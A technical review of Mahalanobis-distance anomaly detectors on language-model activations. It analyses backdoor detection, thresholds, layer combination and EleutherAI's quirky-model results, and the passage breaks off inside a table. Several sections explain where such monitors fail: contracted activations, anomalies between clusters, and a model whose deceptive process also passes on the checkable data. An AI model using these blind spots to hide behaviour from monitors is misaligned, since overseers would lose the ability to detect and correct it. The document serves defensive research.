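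Shrinkage reduces sensitivity in directions where normal activations barely vary. If the average variance is 1 and α is 0.1, a direction with a true variance of 0.001 gets a shrunk variance of about 0.1, so a displacement along it adds about a hundredth as much to the squared distance as it would with the true variance. *DUP* (2025), a backdoor defence for language models, fits a shrunk covariance matrix to clean data. Liu and colleagues fit theirs to 8,000 benign instructions and still add a constant to the diagonal, which has a similar effect.

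Another remedy is to keep only the top principal components, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If there are far fewer of these than examples, their variances are easy to estimate. But the detector no longer sees anything that happens in the other directions. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, keeping only the direction along the diagonal gives the point (1, −1) a D² of 0, where the full distance gave it 20. (Seldon's *alibi_detect.od.pytorch.mahalanobis* has a milder version as its default, which drops only eigenvectors with eigenvalues below one millionth.)

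The diagonal distance needs only d variances, and 200 Gaussian values are enough to estimate each one to within about 10%. LCF can therefore use 200 clean examples at each layer of a model with 4,096 coordinates, where a full covariance matrix estimated from those examples would have at most 199 nonzero eigenvalues. But the diagonal distance ignores correlations, and in the two-dimensional example, ignoring the correlation reversed the ranking.

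### What EleutherAI used

In its first update on the quirky Mistral 7B models, EleutherAI doesn't say how many trusted examples it used or how it inverted the covariance matrix for the Mahalanobis score. But for a related score, a ratio of two Gaussian likelihoods, it first projected the data onto the directions in which the trusted covariance matrix is nonzero, because the data sets were small compared with the dimension. Mistral 7B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so at least some trusted sets probably contained no more than about 4,000 examples. If the Mahalanobis score used the same projection, it was equivalent to using a pseudo-inverse, and all the trusted examples had the same score at any given layer.

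In the original quirky-model experiments, Mallen and colleagues avoided estimating a large covariance matrix by fitting the Gaussian to the outputs of probes instead of the activations. They trained a probe at every layer, on up to 4,000 examples. Each layer contributes one number, so the covariance matrix has only a few dozen rows.

EleutherAI also tried the remedy of keeping only the top principal components. The full distance had an average AUROC of 0.871 and the principal-component version 0.796, which suggests that the discarded directions carried useful information. The real gap may be smaller, because the two averages don't seem to cover the same data sets. On the nine data sets for which the update lists both scores, the averages are 0.871 and 0.828, and the principal-component version did better on two of them. The full distance still scored higher on average, even though the trusted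 sets were probably too small to estimate it properly.

### Combining layers

Those averages come from scores combined across layers, and combining them made a large difference. Over the same nine data sets, the full distance at a single layer had an average AUROC of about 0.74. The most striking case was the population data set, where the model has to say whether a city has more than a certain number of inhabitants. The single-layer average there was 0.635, and the combined score was 1.000.

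A score combined across layers can detect anomalies better than the score from any single layer. Suppose two normal inputs score 10 and 0 at one layer, and 0 and 10 at another. Two anomalies score 8 and 7 at the first layer, and 8 and 9 at the second. Each layer has an AUROC of 0.5, because each anomaly outscores only one of the two normal inputs. But the scores from the two layers sum to 10 for each normal input and 16 for each anomaly, so the combined AUROC is 1.

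On the population data, a simpler explanation may be that some layers worked well and others poorly. An isolation forest, which looks for points that random cuts easily separate from the rest, averaged 0.697 over the same layers but reached 0.971 at layer 13. If the Mahalanobis score varied as much, the combined score may have succeeded because of a few layers with large distances.

EleutherAI doesn't state how it combines layers, which matters when comparing its results with those of Johnston and colleagues, who later reported an average of 0.816 for nominally the same score on Mistral. They list no layer-combined result for it on addition or hemisphere, for example, so a different treatment of layers may account for some of the difference between the two sets of results.

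The simplest rule is to average the layer scores, as Liu and colleagues do over eight selected layers. However, a layer whose normal scores vary widely can dominate the average. LCF prevents this by converting each layer's distance to a z-score. It then computes a second Mahalanobis distance on the vector of z-scores, one per layer, using Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. This second distance accounts for the tendency of neighbouring layers' scores to rise and fall together. Joining the activations themselves into one long vector would also capture relations between layers, but 32 layers of 4,096 coordinates would give 131,072 coordinates, making the covariance far harder to estimate.

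Using all layers can weaken detection when only a few of them carry the signal. In one test of LCF, on Qwen2.5-14B, the best single layer separated triggered from clean prompts with an AUROC of 0.989, but the attack got past the combined detector 10% of the time. Raising an alarm whenever any one layer looks unusual would keep such a signal, but it would also raise more false alarms. With 32 independent layers and a 5% false-alarm rate at each, 81% of normal inputs would set off at least one alarm.

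### Setting the threshold

If activations were Gaussian and their covariance matrix were known exactly, one could take the threshold from the chi-squared distribution. For 4,096 coordinates, 5% of normal inputs would have a D² above 4,246. With an estimated covariance matrix, this threshold fails badly even when the data are perfectly Gaussian:

| Trusted examples | Average D² of new normal inputs | Share of them above 4,246 |
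|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 8,196 | nearly all |
| 40,960 | 4,551 | over 99% |
| 409,600 | 4,137 | 12% |

Even a hundred examples per coordinate give more than twice the intended number of false alarms. Scoring the trusted examples used for fitting would not reveal the problem, because their D² averages d(n − 1)/n, just under 4,096, in all three rows. The rescaled F distribution corrects for estimating the mean and covariance, but only for Gaussian data and the plain inverse. It doesn't apply after shrinkage or to a combination of correlated layers.

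The alternative is to set the threshold by ranking the scores of trusted inputs held out of the fitting. With 199 held-out scores, for example, a new normal input from the same source has a 10% chance of exceeding the 20th highest. This holds for any scoring rule and any distribution without ties. The 10% is an average over possible held-out sets, and the true rate varies between sets of 199 with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. Lower false-alarm rates require more data, with at least 999 held-out inputs needed for a target of one in 1,000.

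When there are too few trusted examples to set some aside for choosing the threshold, one can leave them out one at a time. LCF refits the combination of layers without each of its 200 clean examples in turn, scores the missing example, and sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of those scores. This should give a false-alarm rate of 10%, but in the backdoor tests the four models averaged between 12.5% and 15.7%. The paper attributes this to the small sample, which may be part of the cause, but sampling error alone should push the rate below the target about as often as above it. Another possible cause is that the procedure appears to refit only the last stage. The mean and standard deviation of each coordinate still come from all 200 examples, including the one left out, so that example looks slightly more normal than a new input would.

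Held-out data also have to resemble the normal inputs that the detector will receive in use. LCF needed separate calibration data for email and for questions about code, because calibration on general instructions did not carry over. In the quirky-model test, the trusted questions are easy and the test questions are hard, a mismatch that Mallen and colleagues warn may make it difficult to choose a threshold. On the population data, EleutherAI's plot of layer 16 showed Alice's hard questions well apart from her easy ones. Suppose held-out easy questions score around 100, Alice's hard questions around 200 and Bob's around 300. The AUROC would be 1, but a threshold set on the easy questions would flag every hard question, whether the model was answering as Alice or as Bob.

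## Which changes in activations can the score see, and which does it miss?

A detector can only separate inputs whose scores differ, however well its threshold is set. If we model trusted data as Gaussian, we can calculate how far an anomaly must move an activation before the score responds. Except where a source is named, the formulas and numbers below are original calculations from this model. They describe idealised data rather than measurements on a network.

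### How large a shift must be

Suppose normal activations follow a Gaussian in d dimensions whose mean and covariance matrix are known exactly, and anomalous activations follow the same Gaussian shifted by a fixed vector. Let λ (no subscript, unlike the eigenvalues λᵢ) be the squared length of that vector after whitening, which gives every direction a variance of 1. A shift of 5 standard deviations along one direction gives λ = 25. Johnston and colleagues measured a different quantity on real models, a separation ratio that divides by the total variance instead of whitening each direction.

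For a normal input, D² has a chi-squared distribution with mean d and variance 2d. For an anomalous input, rotate the whitened space so that the whole shift lies along the first axis. The first coordinate is then √λ + Z, where Z is a standard Gaussian variable, and its square is

(√λ + Z)² = Z² + 2√λ Z + λ

A normal input would have only Z² here. The other two terms add λ to the mean of D² and 4λ to its variance, so an anomalous input's D² has mean d + λ and variance 2d + 4λ.

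The AUROC is the probability that an anomalous score exceeds an independent normal one. The difference between the two has mean λ and variance (2d + 4λ) + 2d = 4(d + λ). When d is large, each score is a sum of many small terms and is close to Gaussian, which gives

AUROC ≈ Φ(λ / (2√(d + λ)))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The table gives results for d = 4,096. Its last column shows a detector that is given the direction of the shift and scores each input only by its coordinate along that direction. This detector's AUROC is Φ(√(λ/2)) for any d.

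| Shift in standard deviations | λ | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, direction known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.58 | 0.9998 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.78 | over 0.9999 |
| 15 | 225 | 0.96 | over 0.9999 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.999 | over 0.9999 |

The Mahalanobis score barely does better than chance at detecting a shift of 5 standard deviations along a single direction, even though the shift would be easy to detect by measuring that direction alone. At a threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs, the score flags about 9% of these anomalies. The shift adds 25 to D² on average, but D² also includes the other 4,095 directions, which carry no information about the anomaly and add random variation with a standard deviation of about 90.

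Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) saw the same effect in a simulation in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. Their normal and anomalous groups differed in the mean of one dimension. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 83%, while a score that cancelled the uninformative dimensions reached 100%.

As long as λ is much smaller than d, the AUROC depends almost entirely on λ/√d. The chi-squared test has the same property, since it also rejects when a sum of squares is large. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, explain that the test becomes powerless as d grows if λ/√d goes to zero. A shift in a single coordinate must be on the order of d^(1/4) standard deviations for the test to detect it reliably, which is 8 for d = 4,096. For a test that uses only the largest coordinate, the shift must be on the order of √(2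 log d), or about 4.1.

For the 5-standard-deviation shift, scoring by the largest absolute whitened coordinate would raise the AUROC from 0.58 to about 0.92 if the shift were exactly along one axis. If the shift were spread evenly over all 4,096 axes, each coordinate would move by only 0.08 standard deviations and the largest would hardly change. The Mahalanobis distance gives 0.58 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

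The score is very good at detecting small shifts spread across every direction. A shift of 0.31 standard deviations in each of the 4,096 directions also gives λ = 400, and so an AUROC of 0.999, while any single coordinate would give only 0.59. Arias-Castro and colleagues note that the sum of squares has the best worst-case power of any test against shifts of at least a given total squared length. A defender who knows nothing about the shift's direction therefore can't improve on it in the worst case. The AUROC for a 5-standard-deviation shift is low because the score covers every direction at once.

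These figures hold when the covariance matrix is known exactly. If it is estimated from 8,192 trusted examples, the AUROC falls from 0.58 to about 0.55 for λ = 25 and from 0.999 to about 0.98 for λ = 400.

### A shift along a high-variance direction

How well the score detects a displacement of a given length depends on the variance along its direction. In the 4,096-dimensional space, a displacement of Euclidean length 10 is 20 standard deviations along a direction with variance 0.25, and the AUROC is 0.999. Along a direction with variance 1, it is 10 standard deviations and the AUROC is 0.78. Along one with variance 100, it is one standard deviation and the AUROC is 0.50. Even a detector that knew the direction would reach only 0.76 in that last case, so the score accounts for only part of the failure.

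This matters little when anomalies appear mostly in low-variance directions, as they do in some tests. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, studied an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with photographs of house numbers as the anomalies. The nine principal components with the most variance accounted for about 70% of it. A Mahalanobis score on those nine had an AUROC of 88.1%, while a score on the remaining 503 reached 94.1%, slightly above the 93.9% for all 512. Yet the 503 were little use for the classifier's own task, since a new classifier trained on them got 20.5% of the images right, compared with 94.1% for one trained on the top nine.

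Ren and colleagues found the opposite pattern. Their normal images came from CIFAR-100 and their anomalies from CIFAR-10, which contains similar photographs of different objects. The two groups differed in the 120 directions with the most variance and looked alike in the rest. But the remaining directions still contributed much of the total score, which had an AUROC of 75%. Ren and colleagues then took the distance to the nearest class and subtracted a second Mahalanobis distance, measured from a single Gaussian fitted to all the training images. This largely cancels the contribution of directions in which the classes don't differ, and it raised the AUROC to 81%. The method requires trusted data sorted into classes, because with only one class the two distances are equal and every input scores 0.

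The kind of anomaly may explain the contrast. House numbers look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs, so they may disturb features that stay almost constant across normal images. An unfamiliar animal probably activates the same features as familiar ones, in a slightly different combination. The network also matters. Janiak and colleagues found that a few high-variance directions were enough for good detection in some image models, while other models required most of the directions or gave the best results with the low-variance ones.

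Nobody can reliably pick the useful directions without seeing the anomalies. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) computed principal components from normal and out-of-distribution images together and kept whichever number of components gave the best AUROC. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average across four ImageNet classifiers. But for one of the classifiers, the 32 components that helped with one set of out-of-distribution images made detection much worse on two others.

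### Anomalies nearer the mean than normal inputs

Anomalies can also have the same mean as normal activations but less spread. If their standard deviation is 1% smaller in every direction, their D² averages 4,014 instead of 4,096, and the AUROC is 0.26. If it is 5% smaller, the AUROC is 0.0005, which means the score separates the groups almost perfectly but gives anomalies lower scores than normal activations. These small reductions have a large effect because they lower the contribution of every direction at once.

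A defender could not just reverse the ranking, because other anomalies would still have high distances. A typicality test, which flags unusually low distances as well as high ones, would catch the 5% contraction, because its D² values average more than four standard deviations below 4,096, using the standard deviation of D² on normal activations. The test would be little help in detecting the 1% contraction, whose average is less than one standard deviation below 4,096.

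Researchers first found the problem in models of whole images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a density model on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images of house numbers. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a more probable image. New CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.46 bits and house numbers 2.39, so the model assigned higher likelihood to a kind of image it had never seen than to the kind it was trained on. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.59 bits. Two other types of density model also assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs.

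Their explanation describes a case like the contracted cloud. The pixel values of the two data sets have roughly the same means, but the house numbers vary less in all three colour channels. Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the log-likelihood by a quadratic around the shared mean and showed that, for one version of their model, data with less variance should get a higher likelihood. As a check, they reduced the variance by making images greyer, which raised the likelihood of both data sets. The log-likelihood of a Gaussian is exactly quadratic, so the argument applies to the Mahalanobis score without approximation.

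Müller and Hein found that, in the SwinV2-B image classifier, inputs with short activation vectors got low anomaly scores whether or not they were out of distribution. Many of the out-of-distribution images had short vectors, so the score missed them. Artificially lengthening those vectors improved detection, and shortening them made it worse. The score also often misses plain black or other single-colour images, even though they seem easy to detect, because images with little variation often activate the network weakly and so produce short vectors.

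By analogy, a language model that misbehaves by skipping some of its usual computation could produce an activation unusually close to the mean of normal activations, which would get an especially low anomaly score.

### Anomalies between clusters

A Gaussian has a single peak, but trusted activations may form several groups, for example one for each topic or answer. Suppose that along one direction half of the trusted points lie around −10 and half around 10, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 101. An anomaly at 0 is ten standard deviations from both groups, yet its D² is 0, while the average trusted point has a D² of about 1.

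If the score used only this direction, anomalies around 0 would give an AUROC close to 0. With 4,096 directions, the difference of 1 is small compared with the noise, so the AUROC is about 0.5. In both cases, the distance between the groups inflates the variance, so activations in the gap between them score as the most normal along this direction.

The standard remedy in image classification is to compute a mean for each class and a shared covariance matrix for the spread within classes, then score each input by its distance from the nearest mean. The anomaly at 0 would then be ten standard deviations from either group. A defender with unlabelled prompts would have to find the groups first.

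Separate means don't always help. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's main test, the AUROC was 93.92% both with one mean for all ten classes and with a separate mean for each class. Most of the signal in that test was in low-variance directions. The class means can't be far apart in these directions, because the distance between them would add variance, so the choice of mean hardly affects the score.

### A harmless shift between trusted and test data

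So far, the normal test inputs have come from the same distribution as the trusted data. In practice, they may differ from that data in length, subject or difficulty. In one extreme case, the SciQ data set of Johnston and colleagues, nearly all the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data and "false" in the test data.

Let h be the harmless shift of all test inputs after whitening, and a the additional shift of the anomalous ones. The squared shift of a normal test input is |h|², and that of an anomalous one is |h + a|². The average gap between their scores is therefore

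|h + a|² − |h|² = |a|² + 2h·a

where h·a is the dot product, which is positive when the two shifts point in similar directions and negative when they point in opposing ones. Replacing λ in the numerator by this gap, and λ under the square root by the sum of the two squared shifts, gives the new AUROC.

If the shifts are perpendicular, the ranking gets only slightly worse. When both are 20 standard deviations, the AUROC is 0.997 instead of 0.999. A threshold set on trusted data to flag 5% of normal inputs would now flag about 99% of them, but a threshold set on typical test inputs would still work.

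If the shifts oppose each other, the ranking can reverse. Suppose difficult questions move normal activations by 20 standard deviations in one direction. An anomalous process that skips the difficult part might move them only 10 in that direction. The anomalies are then nearer to the trusted data than the normal test inputs are, so the AUROC is about 0.01.

A harmless shift can also make the score look better than it is. If the anomaly adds 10 standard deviations in the same direction as the harmless 20, the AUROC is 0.9997. Without the harmless shift, the same anomaly would give 0.78. This happens because the score squares the deviation, so going from 20 to 30 adds 500 to the score, while going from 0 to 10 adds 100. A high AUROC on hard questions may therefore be partly due to fitting the detector to easy ones.

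### Rarity and unusual processes

Each of these failures has some technical remedy. A more general objection is that the score measures the wrong thing. Li, Lu and colleagues raise this objection to feature-based out-of-distribution detection, which tests whether an input's features lie far from those seen in training rather than whether the input comes from another distribution.

A density model estimates p(x), how common x is among normal inputs. Judging whether x is out of distribution (OOD) requires comparing this with how common x is among OOD inputs, using the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x). In general, the ratio can't be inferred from the denominator alone. Unlike a density, the ratio stays the same under any invertible change of coordinates, so it avoids the problem that Le Lan and Dinh raise.

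In their simplest example, normal inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and anomalies follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Scoring by distance from the true normal mean gives an AUROC of 0.86. If the model's mean is instead placed far to the left, larger values always score higher and the AUROC rises to 0.92, the best possible. This model fits the normal data worse but detects anomalies better because its mean encodes which side they are on. Li, Lu and colleagues found a similar conflict with real features. When they gradually replaced the estimated covariance matrix of an ImageNet classifier's features with the identity matrix, the fit to normal data got worse and detection steadily improved.

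Sometimes the features do not contain the difference. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a small classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537. This is less of a problem for mechanistic anomaly detection, because if a model produces its answers in two different ways, its computation must differ somewhere, though perhaps at a layer or token the detector does not read.

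But even a perfect test of whether an input came from a different distribution would not show that the model processed it abnormally, which mechanistic anomaly detection also has to establish.

In a study of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet by Li, Zhu and colleagues, the score erred in both directions. In the lower layers, common words lay near the centre of the fitted Gaussian and rare words at its edge, so an ordinary sentence could score high because of its vocabulary. This effect weakened in the upper layers. Sentences that violate common sense, such as one in which a customer serves a waitress, did not score noticeably higher than normal ones at any intermediate layer. Yet the models had the information to detect them, since their final word predictions picked out these sentences about as accurately as they did other kinds of anomaly. These anomalies are in the text, not in the model's processing,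 but they show that distance from the mean can track word frequency while missing a difference that affects the output.

Johnston and colleagues suggest a more modest role for anomaly scores, which could filter out suspicious episodes or trigger a deeper investigation. They think simple methods may generally work as weak detectors, which could be useful when stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses will probably need better detectors and tests.

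A rough calculation supports them. For the shift of 10 standard deviations, the score has a mediocre AUROC of 0.78, and a threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs catches about 29% of the anomalies. If ten of 10,000 inputs are anomalous, reviewers would examine about 500 inputs and find about three of the ten, whereas a random sample of 500 would contain 0.5 anomalies on average. If the behaviour recurs and each occurrence has an independent 29% chance of being flagged, ten occurrences give a 97% chance of catching at least one. That may be enough for a developer who wants to find a bad behaviour and train it away.

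The weak point of this reply is its assumption that the chances to catch an anomaly are independent. Repeated chances help when the score misses an anomaly through random variation, but not when it misses a whole kind of anomaly because of where those activations lie, since every new occurrence lies there too. The contracted cloud is the worst case. If its standard deviations were only 1% smaller than normal, about 0.5% of the anomalies would exceed the threshold that 5% of normal inputs exceed. Reviewers who followed the score would then find these anomalies at a tenth of the rate they would by picking inputs at random.

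## How well did the score do on models trained to answer in two ways?

The first results on quirky language models were very good. The best version of Mallen and colleagues' detector had an average AUROC of 0.95 over their data sets, though a 2024 workshop version of the paper gives the average as 94%. EleutherAI reports a figure close to 0.99 for the data sets on which the models had clearly learned both ways of answering. The first version of the paper, from December 2023, covered only addition, where every variant of the detector averaged at least 0.98 over eight models.

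These figures come from a Mahalanobis distance, but one that compares the outputs of linear probes, not the activations themselves.

### Distances between probe outputs

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a prediction. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's easy questions to predict the answer, then fitted the mean and covariance matrix to the probes' outputs from all layers.

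This makes the vector far shorter. For Mistral 7B, one number from each of the 32 layers replaces 131,072 coordinates.

Mallen and colleagues found that in Bob's contexts, probes on middle layers usually still track the correct answer, while probes on later layers often match what the model is about to say. In Alice's contexts these are the same, so the probes' outputs rise and fall together. When Bob gets a question wrong, a middle probe may indicate "true" and a late one "false". As with the point (1, −1) in the two-dimensional example, each value is ordinary and only the combination is unusual. This explanation also fits their observation that detection worked best with the probes that generalised least predictably, since the outputs of those probes differ more from one another on unfamiliar data.

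A probe's weakness is that it discards everything except the one direction it measures. If Bob's rule gives the right answer, as it does for Tokyo in the hemisphere data, the middle and late probes should agree. A detector then needs another cue to flag the prompt, and in these first experiments the name "Bob" was always available.

### More names

The probe-based detector did significantly worse when the names varied. EleutherAI had expected little difference, because a good probe should ignore the name in the prompt. Johnston and colleagues made the same comparison for Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, using Mistral 7B. On every data set except modular addition, the extra names did not improve detection, and in many cases they made it much worse.

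They take this as support for their suspicion that the original detectors relied on the names. The formula for D² suggests how they could have. If every trusted prompt contains "Alice", the trusted activations vary very little in the directions that encode the name, so even a small displacement along those directions adds a lot to the distance. With four trusted names, the activations vary more in those directions, and the same displacement adds less. Alice's test prompts now also contain unfamiliar names, so their distances go up too.

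However, the extra names also changed the model's task. It had to learn which of 32 names went with which way of answering, and if it learned this less well, the AUROC would fall even for a detector that had never used the names. The comparison can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Raw activations on Mistral 7B

To find a better method than the probe-based one, EleutherAI returned to the model's activations. The team fine-tuned Mistral 7B v0.1 on all twelve data sets but dropped two, authors and capitals, because the model began to overfit before it learned to treat Bob-like names differently. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance on residual-stream activations, combined across layers, had the highest average AUROC of any online score, 0.871. The project had aimed to develop more mechanistic detectors, but *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, a short post announcing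 the work, reports that none of the new methods consistently beat baselines that use only activations.

The 0.871 is an average over nine data sets (the update lists no result for this score on squaring):

| Data set | All test questions | Alice and Bob agree | Alice and Bob disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
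| Modular addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.988 | 0.991 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.721 | 0.721 |
| SciQ (science questions) | 0.595 | 0.519 | 0.419 |
| Natural language inference | 0.568 | 0.565 | 0.575 |
| Average | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.856 |

No data set is close to the overall average of 0.871. The top six average 0.998 and the bottom three average 0.617, so the overall figure mostly reflects how many data sets of each kind happened to be in the collection.

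On the top six, the score did just as well on questions where Bob's rule gives the correct answer, so the detector was not merely responding to wrong answers.

The detector may be responding to the group a name belongs to, and the modular addition result makes this look likely in at least one case. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition among the data sets on which Mistral failed to learn the second way of answering, and its measured quirkiness there was low, yet the AUROC was 1.000. One explanation is that fine-tuning taught the model to sort the names into two groups, which would let the detector separate the prompts almost perfectly, even though the model still answered most of them in the same way. Some of the other perfect scores may also depend on this kind of sorting, although on those data sets the model did use the groups to decide how to answer.

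A few of the successes also seem to depend on the rescaling in the Mahalanobis formula. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* compares the AUROC at each layer with the separation ratio, which is the squared distance between the mean activations of the Alice and Bob prompts divided by the total variance of both groups together. Layers with a higher ratio generally had a higher AUROC. The three clear exceptions were Mistral layers, one each on population, addition and subtraction, where the AUROC was fairly high despite a low ratio. A shift along a low-variance direction could produce this pattern, because it hardly raises the ratio but can add a lot to the Mahalanobis distance. EleutherAI doesn't test whether that happened at these layers.

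### Why population is easy and sentiment is hard

EleutherAI also plotted the activations along their top principal components, the directions in which they vary most. At layer 1, the population data form tight clusters unrelated to who is answering, how hard the question is or what the answer is. By layer 16, the first component clearly separates Bob's prompts from Alice's, and the second separates Alice's hard questions from the trusted easy ones. By layer 28, the clusters are even further apart.

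So there is a large harmless shift between trusted and test data, and a large anomalous shift in a different direction. Principal components are perpendicular, and a perpendicular harmless shift does little damage to the ranking. (Whitening can change the angle between the two shifts, so the plot is only suggestive.)

EleutherAI suggests that the second component may track the logarithm of the city's population, which defines a question's difficulty in this data set. Johnston and colleagues found that all of Alice's easy population questions had the answer "true" and all of her hard ones had the answer "false", so the component might also partly track the answer. But the answer can't explain the perfect AUROC, because Alice and Bob both answer "false" on the hard questions where they agree, and the score still separates them completely.

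The task in the sentiment data is to judge whether a product review is positive. In the plots for layer 16, true statements separate from false ones, and questions on which the two characters agree partly separate from those on which they disagree. Alice's prompts and Bob's do not separate at that layer. By layer 28 they separate a little, mainly where the characters agree and the answer is "true".

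Bob's rule for sentiment is to look for any of about 2,000 positive words. Judging a review properly presumably also involves detecting those words, so much of the processing may be the same for both characters. EleutherAI raises the possibility that quirky models compute both answers for every prompt and pick one at the end. If Mistral does this for sentiment, the distance would have little to detect until the last layers. The partial separation by agreement at layer 16 fits this account, because it suggests that the activations reflect both the review's opinion and the presence of positive words, whichever character the prompt names.

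In the original two-name experiments, Mallen and colleagues tried a variant of their score that subtracts the diagonal of the covariance matrix, and its AUROC on sentiment was at least 0.90 with every kind of probe. The later detector used different inputs, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the fall to 0.687 is what one would expect if much of the earlier success had come from detecting the name.

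The high-variance directions still carry some signal. EleutherAI's principal-component version beat the full distance on only two data sets, sentiment (0.760 against 0.687) and natural language inference (0.673 against 0.568). The full distance also includes thousands of other directions, which seem to contribute mostly noise on these two data sets.

### SciQ and natural language inference

The SciQ failure probably has a different cause, the flip from nearly all "true" answers in the trusted data to nearly all "false" answers in the test data. So on a typical hard question where the characters disagree, Alice answers "false", which is rare in the trusted data, and Bob answers "true", which is common there. To the extent that activations reflect the answer, Bob's prompts look more like the trusted data than Alice's do.

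The results fit this. On questions where the characters disagree, the AUROC was 0.419, below chance. For the principal-component version it was 0.195, while on questions where they agree it was 0.496. (The overall figure of 0.595 is higher than both subset figures for the full distance because it also compares Bob's prompts in one subset with Alice's in the other.)

Detection can work despite a flip in the answers. The flip in population is just as extreme, but Bob's way of answering moved the activations far enough to outweigh it.

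The score's poor result on natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, has no such obvious explanation. The score was close to chance whether or not the characters agreed. A Mahalanobis distance on other features of the same model, estimates of how much each attention head affects the answer, had an AUROC of 0.908, so the model's two ways of answering do differ internally. The activations EleutherAI used either lacked this difference or contained it in a form that the distance obscured.

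### Why the later average is 0.816

Johnston and colleagues report an average of 0.816 for the same detector on Mistral, where EleutherAI had reported 0.871. The choice of data sets does not seem to explain the difference. The 2025 paper states that it excludes combinations of model and data set without anomalous behaviour, which should remove modular addition for Mistral, but removing it from EleutherAI's nine results would only lower the average to 0.855. The paper also seems to have kept modular addition, because its average for another score, the local outlier factor, is 0.846, and this number is only possible if modular addition is included. EleutherAI's average for that score was also 0.846, so the models and test data were probably the same.

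The results for single layers also make a weaker detector unlikely:

| Data set | Average layer, EleutherAI | Average layer, Johnston and colleagues | Layer 25, Johnston and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.900 | 0.891 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 0.908 | 0.899 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.869 | 0.857 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.885 | 0.875 | 0.955 |
| Population | 0.635 | 0.867 | 0.947 |
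| Hemisphere | 0.821 | 0.812 | 0.796 |
| Sentiment | 0.607 | 0.597 | 0.718 |
| SciQ | 0.477 | 0.464 | 0.384 |
| Natural language inference | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.726 |
| Average | 0.739 | 0.757 | 0.836 |

Eight of the nine layer averages changed by 0.013 or less. The ninth, population, rose sharply, and neither source explains why. The average layer therefore did slightly better in the later paper, even though the headline figure was lower. The gap most likely comes from how the layers were combined or selected.

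For most Mistral detectors, the 2025 paper lists a combined result on each data set, and the headline figure is the average of those results. The combined results are missing for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations. If they average 0.816, they are worse than layer 25 alone, which would explain why the paper gives layer 25 as the best choice for this detector, whereas EleutherAI had given the combined score. The 0.816 may instead be a layer-25 average with one data set missing, since leaving out any one of the three data sets with an AUROC of 1.000 gives exactly that number. But there are so many ways to drop a data set that the match could easily be a coincidence.

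Whether EleutherAI's combined score beat layer 25 alone depended on the task. On hemisphere, the combined score reached 0.988, compared with 0.796 for layer 25 alone. On natural language inference, the combined score was 0.568 and layer 25 alone scored 0.726. A defender with no labelled anomalies could not know which to use for a given task.

### Nine data sets, and fewer kinds of anomaly

These experiments show that a score that takes little compute can work under fairly demanding conditions. It picked out Bob's prompts on six data sets, even though the test questions were harder and the names were new.

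The results are much less informative about how often to expect this. As EleutherAI notes, Bob has a single unusual strategy in each data set. If that strategy moves the activations, the detector catches nearly every prompt, and if it doesn't, the detector does little better than chance, however many prompts there are. So each data set is closer to one trial than to thousands. The four arithmetic data sets in the average aren't separate trials either, because Bob makes the same first-digit mistake in all of them. The other five data sets average 0.768, and the score worked well on two of them.

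The tasks are also simple. Every question has two possible answers, and a name in the prompt alone switches the behaviour. Johnston and colleagues call the manipulations quite artificial and warn that performance on real tasks could fall to chance. Bob's mistakes come from a faulty rule, not an intent to deceive, so the results may not carry over to a model that is trying to hide something.

Mallen and colleagues describe a case that the test leaves out. Their set-up assumes that the model answers truthfully on the questions people can check and may switch to another process on the rest. A model could instead use one process throughout, which doesn't track the truth but happens to give correct answers wherever people can check. The trusted data would then contain the process that the detector is supposed to flag, and the activations it produces would count as normal.

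## Why did the score fall to near chance on a fine-tuned Llama model?

The results so far for raw activations on quirky models all come from Mistral 7B, which EleutherAI used to develop and compare its detectors. Mahalanobis distance performed best of the 19 online scores compared, but the best performer in such a comparison usually owes part of its lead to luck with the particular model. EleutherAI had therefore held back a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, for testing after the comparisons.

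They fine-tuned Llama in the same way as Mistral. Johnston and colleagues give the results by data set, and the Mistral column repeats EleutherAI's combined results:

| Data set | Mistral, layers combined | Llama, layers combined | Llama, average layer | Llama, layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.907 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
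| Squaring | not listed | 1.000 | 0.930 | 0.915 |
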